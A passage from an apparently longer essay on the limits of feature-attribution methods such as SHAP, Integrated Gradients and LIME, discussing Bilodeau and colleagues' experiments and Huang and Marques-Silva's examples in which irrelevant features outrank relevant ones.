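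The closer baseline helps because the score then compares the case with something nearby. In the table, moving the baseline to 0.9 gives all three scores the right sign. This only partly fixes the problem, because the scores now account for a difference of at most 0.4 instead of 4, and the same construction works again for changes much smaller than 0.1.

The model's slope is the natural tool for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that the slope is always reliable within some small enough range of changes, but the size of that range depends on how sharply the model curves. For example, the model 1000·(x − 1)² has a slope of zero at x = 1, yet its output rises by 10 when x moves by 0.1.

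They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease. They then tried to predict which change gave the higher output from whether the feature's score was above a threshold. They also used the size of the score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that look only at inputs close to the test case, such as slopes and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

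The first task was unfair to SHAP. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. Using the score's sign to infer the coefficient's sign would be close to guessing, even for a model that SHAP describes perfectly. A user who knew the average could divide the score by the difference and recover the coefficient. The sign problem probably also partly explains why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum. The theorem is unaffected because it covers any way of interpreting the score.

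Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then querying the model directly. If the model's slope has a known bound, random trials will eventually find any change in output above a given size. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check whether a 5 per cent change to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, can change the output by more than 1 per cent. The test gives no false positives and detects over 90 per cent of such effects. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach suits specific questions better than a general survey of the model.

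### Features that a prediction does not need

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance using sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. All other features are irrelevant and are never needed to keep or change the prediction.

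*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already considered whether irrelevant features could outrank relevant ones, and an exhaustive search of functions with up to four features had found examples. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to construct such examples with more features. All their features are 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional scores agree and the result holds for both.

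In one example, the model outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 at these values guarantees that output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet feature 4 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, while the other three features have −0.12 each.

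This happens because feature 4 matters when the other features are unknown. The average output is 0.19, and learning that feature 4 equals 1 doubles it to 0.38. Once features 1, 2 and 3 are all known, feature 4 adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over both situations, while relevance depends only on whether the prediction is guaranteed.

In a second example, the scores have the opposite fault, because a relevant feature gets 0. The model returns x1 if x3 is 0 and x2 if x3 is 1. At (1, 1, 1) the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 3 is relevant. Its Shapley value is 0 because learning that x3 is 1 lowers the expected output by 0.25 when only feature 1 is known and raises it by 0.25 when only feature 2 is known. The scores of features 1 and 2 are 0.125 and 0.375.

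Reporting the spread of each feature's contributions would alert a user to the second example but not to the first. In the first example, the standard deviation over orders is 0.10 for feature 4, which is irrelevant, and 0.24 for each of the others, so feature 4 looks the most dependable. Reporting each feature's average contribution at each position in the order would be more helpful, because feature 4 adds 0 when it comes last and each of the others adds −0.5.

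Huang and Marques-Silva consider these constructions "decisive arguments" against Shapley explanations. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. But that statement paraphrases the null-player axiom, and feature 4 is not a null player, because it changes the value of most coalitions. Users may well believe that a large score marks a feature the prediction needs. The examples refute that belief, but they don't reveal an error in the scores as averages.

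The proofs also do not show that such cases are common. For ten features, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least 2^247 − 1 of the 2^1024 functions have an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one, so the proven share is negligible. They describe their bounds as loose and leave the true frequency to later research.

An analyst who wants scores that respect relevance can apply the Shapley formula to a different game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, because every sufficient coalition contains a minimal sufficient set without that feature. The feature is therefore a null player and scores zero. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set, and adding it never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient, so its score is positive.

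In the first example the new scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. In the second they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. This is the same split as for the beetle with two mutations, where the temperature scored 2/3 as feature 2 does here. Huang and Marques-Silva mention an earlier proposal to combine Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets, so using one need not rule out the other.

In the game behind the repaired scores, a coalition that guarantees the prediction for all but one of a million inputs has value zero, the same as one that gives no information about the prediction. The scores also can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For a model with a continuous output, the analyst must decide how much the output may vary before the prediction counts as different. This game suits someone who needs a guarantee, such as an engineer checking a safety rule, more than someone who wants to know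 what usually changes the output.

### People as readers of the scores

Instead of a person, all these experiments use a fixed rule, such as sorting the features by score or comparing a score with a threshold. They show what a reader could infer from the scores, but they don't measure what readers actually infer. Someone who also knows the subject might avoid a mistake that the rule makes, or make a worse one.

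At least one of the doubtful inferences appears in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria mattered, and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. But a value near zero can also come from effects that cancel, as in the admissions rule with two zero scores. Checking a criterion would require recalculating the hazard ratio with and without it for several different sets of the other criteria.

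Kwon and Zou appeal to the reader's visual judgment when they compare explanations of handwritten digits. The last stroke of a 9 distinguishes it from a 0, and in one image WeightedSHAP highlights that stroke while the Shapley value does not. But they used their own measure to pick images on which the two methods differed most, and an explanation that looks right to a person may not describe what the network used.

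A controlled study would have to ask questions whose answers the researchers can check by running the model, and compare people who see the scores with people who see only the input and the prediction. In the running example, the researchers could ask what the output will be if feature 3 returns to its baseline. A participant who subtracts the feature's score from the prediction will answer 17, but the model outputs 9.
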